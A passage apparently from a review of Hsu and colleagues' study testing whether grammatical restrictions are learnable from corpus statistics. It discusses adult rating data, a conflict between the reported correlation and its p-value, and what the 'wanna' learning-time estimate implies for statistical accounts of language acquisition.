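Hsu and colleagues tested the ranking by asking 97 native English speakers to rate a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence for each construction on a five-point scale. If people learn these restrictions from statistics, the difference between the two ratings should be larger for restrictions that are easier to learn. Hsu and colleagues report that it was, and that a construction's frequency did not predict the difference (r = −0.08). The strength of the main result is unclear because the printed figures conflict. The paper gives a correlation of 0.35 with a p-value of 0.0045, but with 17 constructions that correlation has a p-value of about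 0.17. Adults' ratings are also only indirect evidence about how children learn.

It can be hard to tell an error from a rule in the corpus. Hsu and colleagues left out two further restrictions, that "hit" and "strike" need an object, because they found more than 5,600 uses without an object, as in "The storm hit."

The estimate for "wanna" is a problem for a purely statistical account even if only the ranking matters. If all the estimates were scaled down so that children could learn this restriction in five years, restrictions with an estimate of three years would take less than two days. Either the calculation greatly overstates the learning time for this rule in particular, or children learn it with help from something that word counts leave out, such as the meaning of the sentence, a related rule they already know or an innate constraint.
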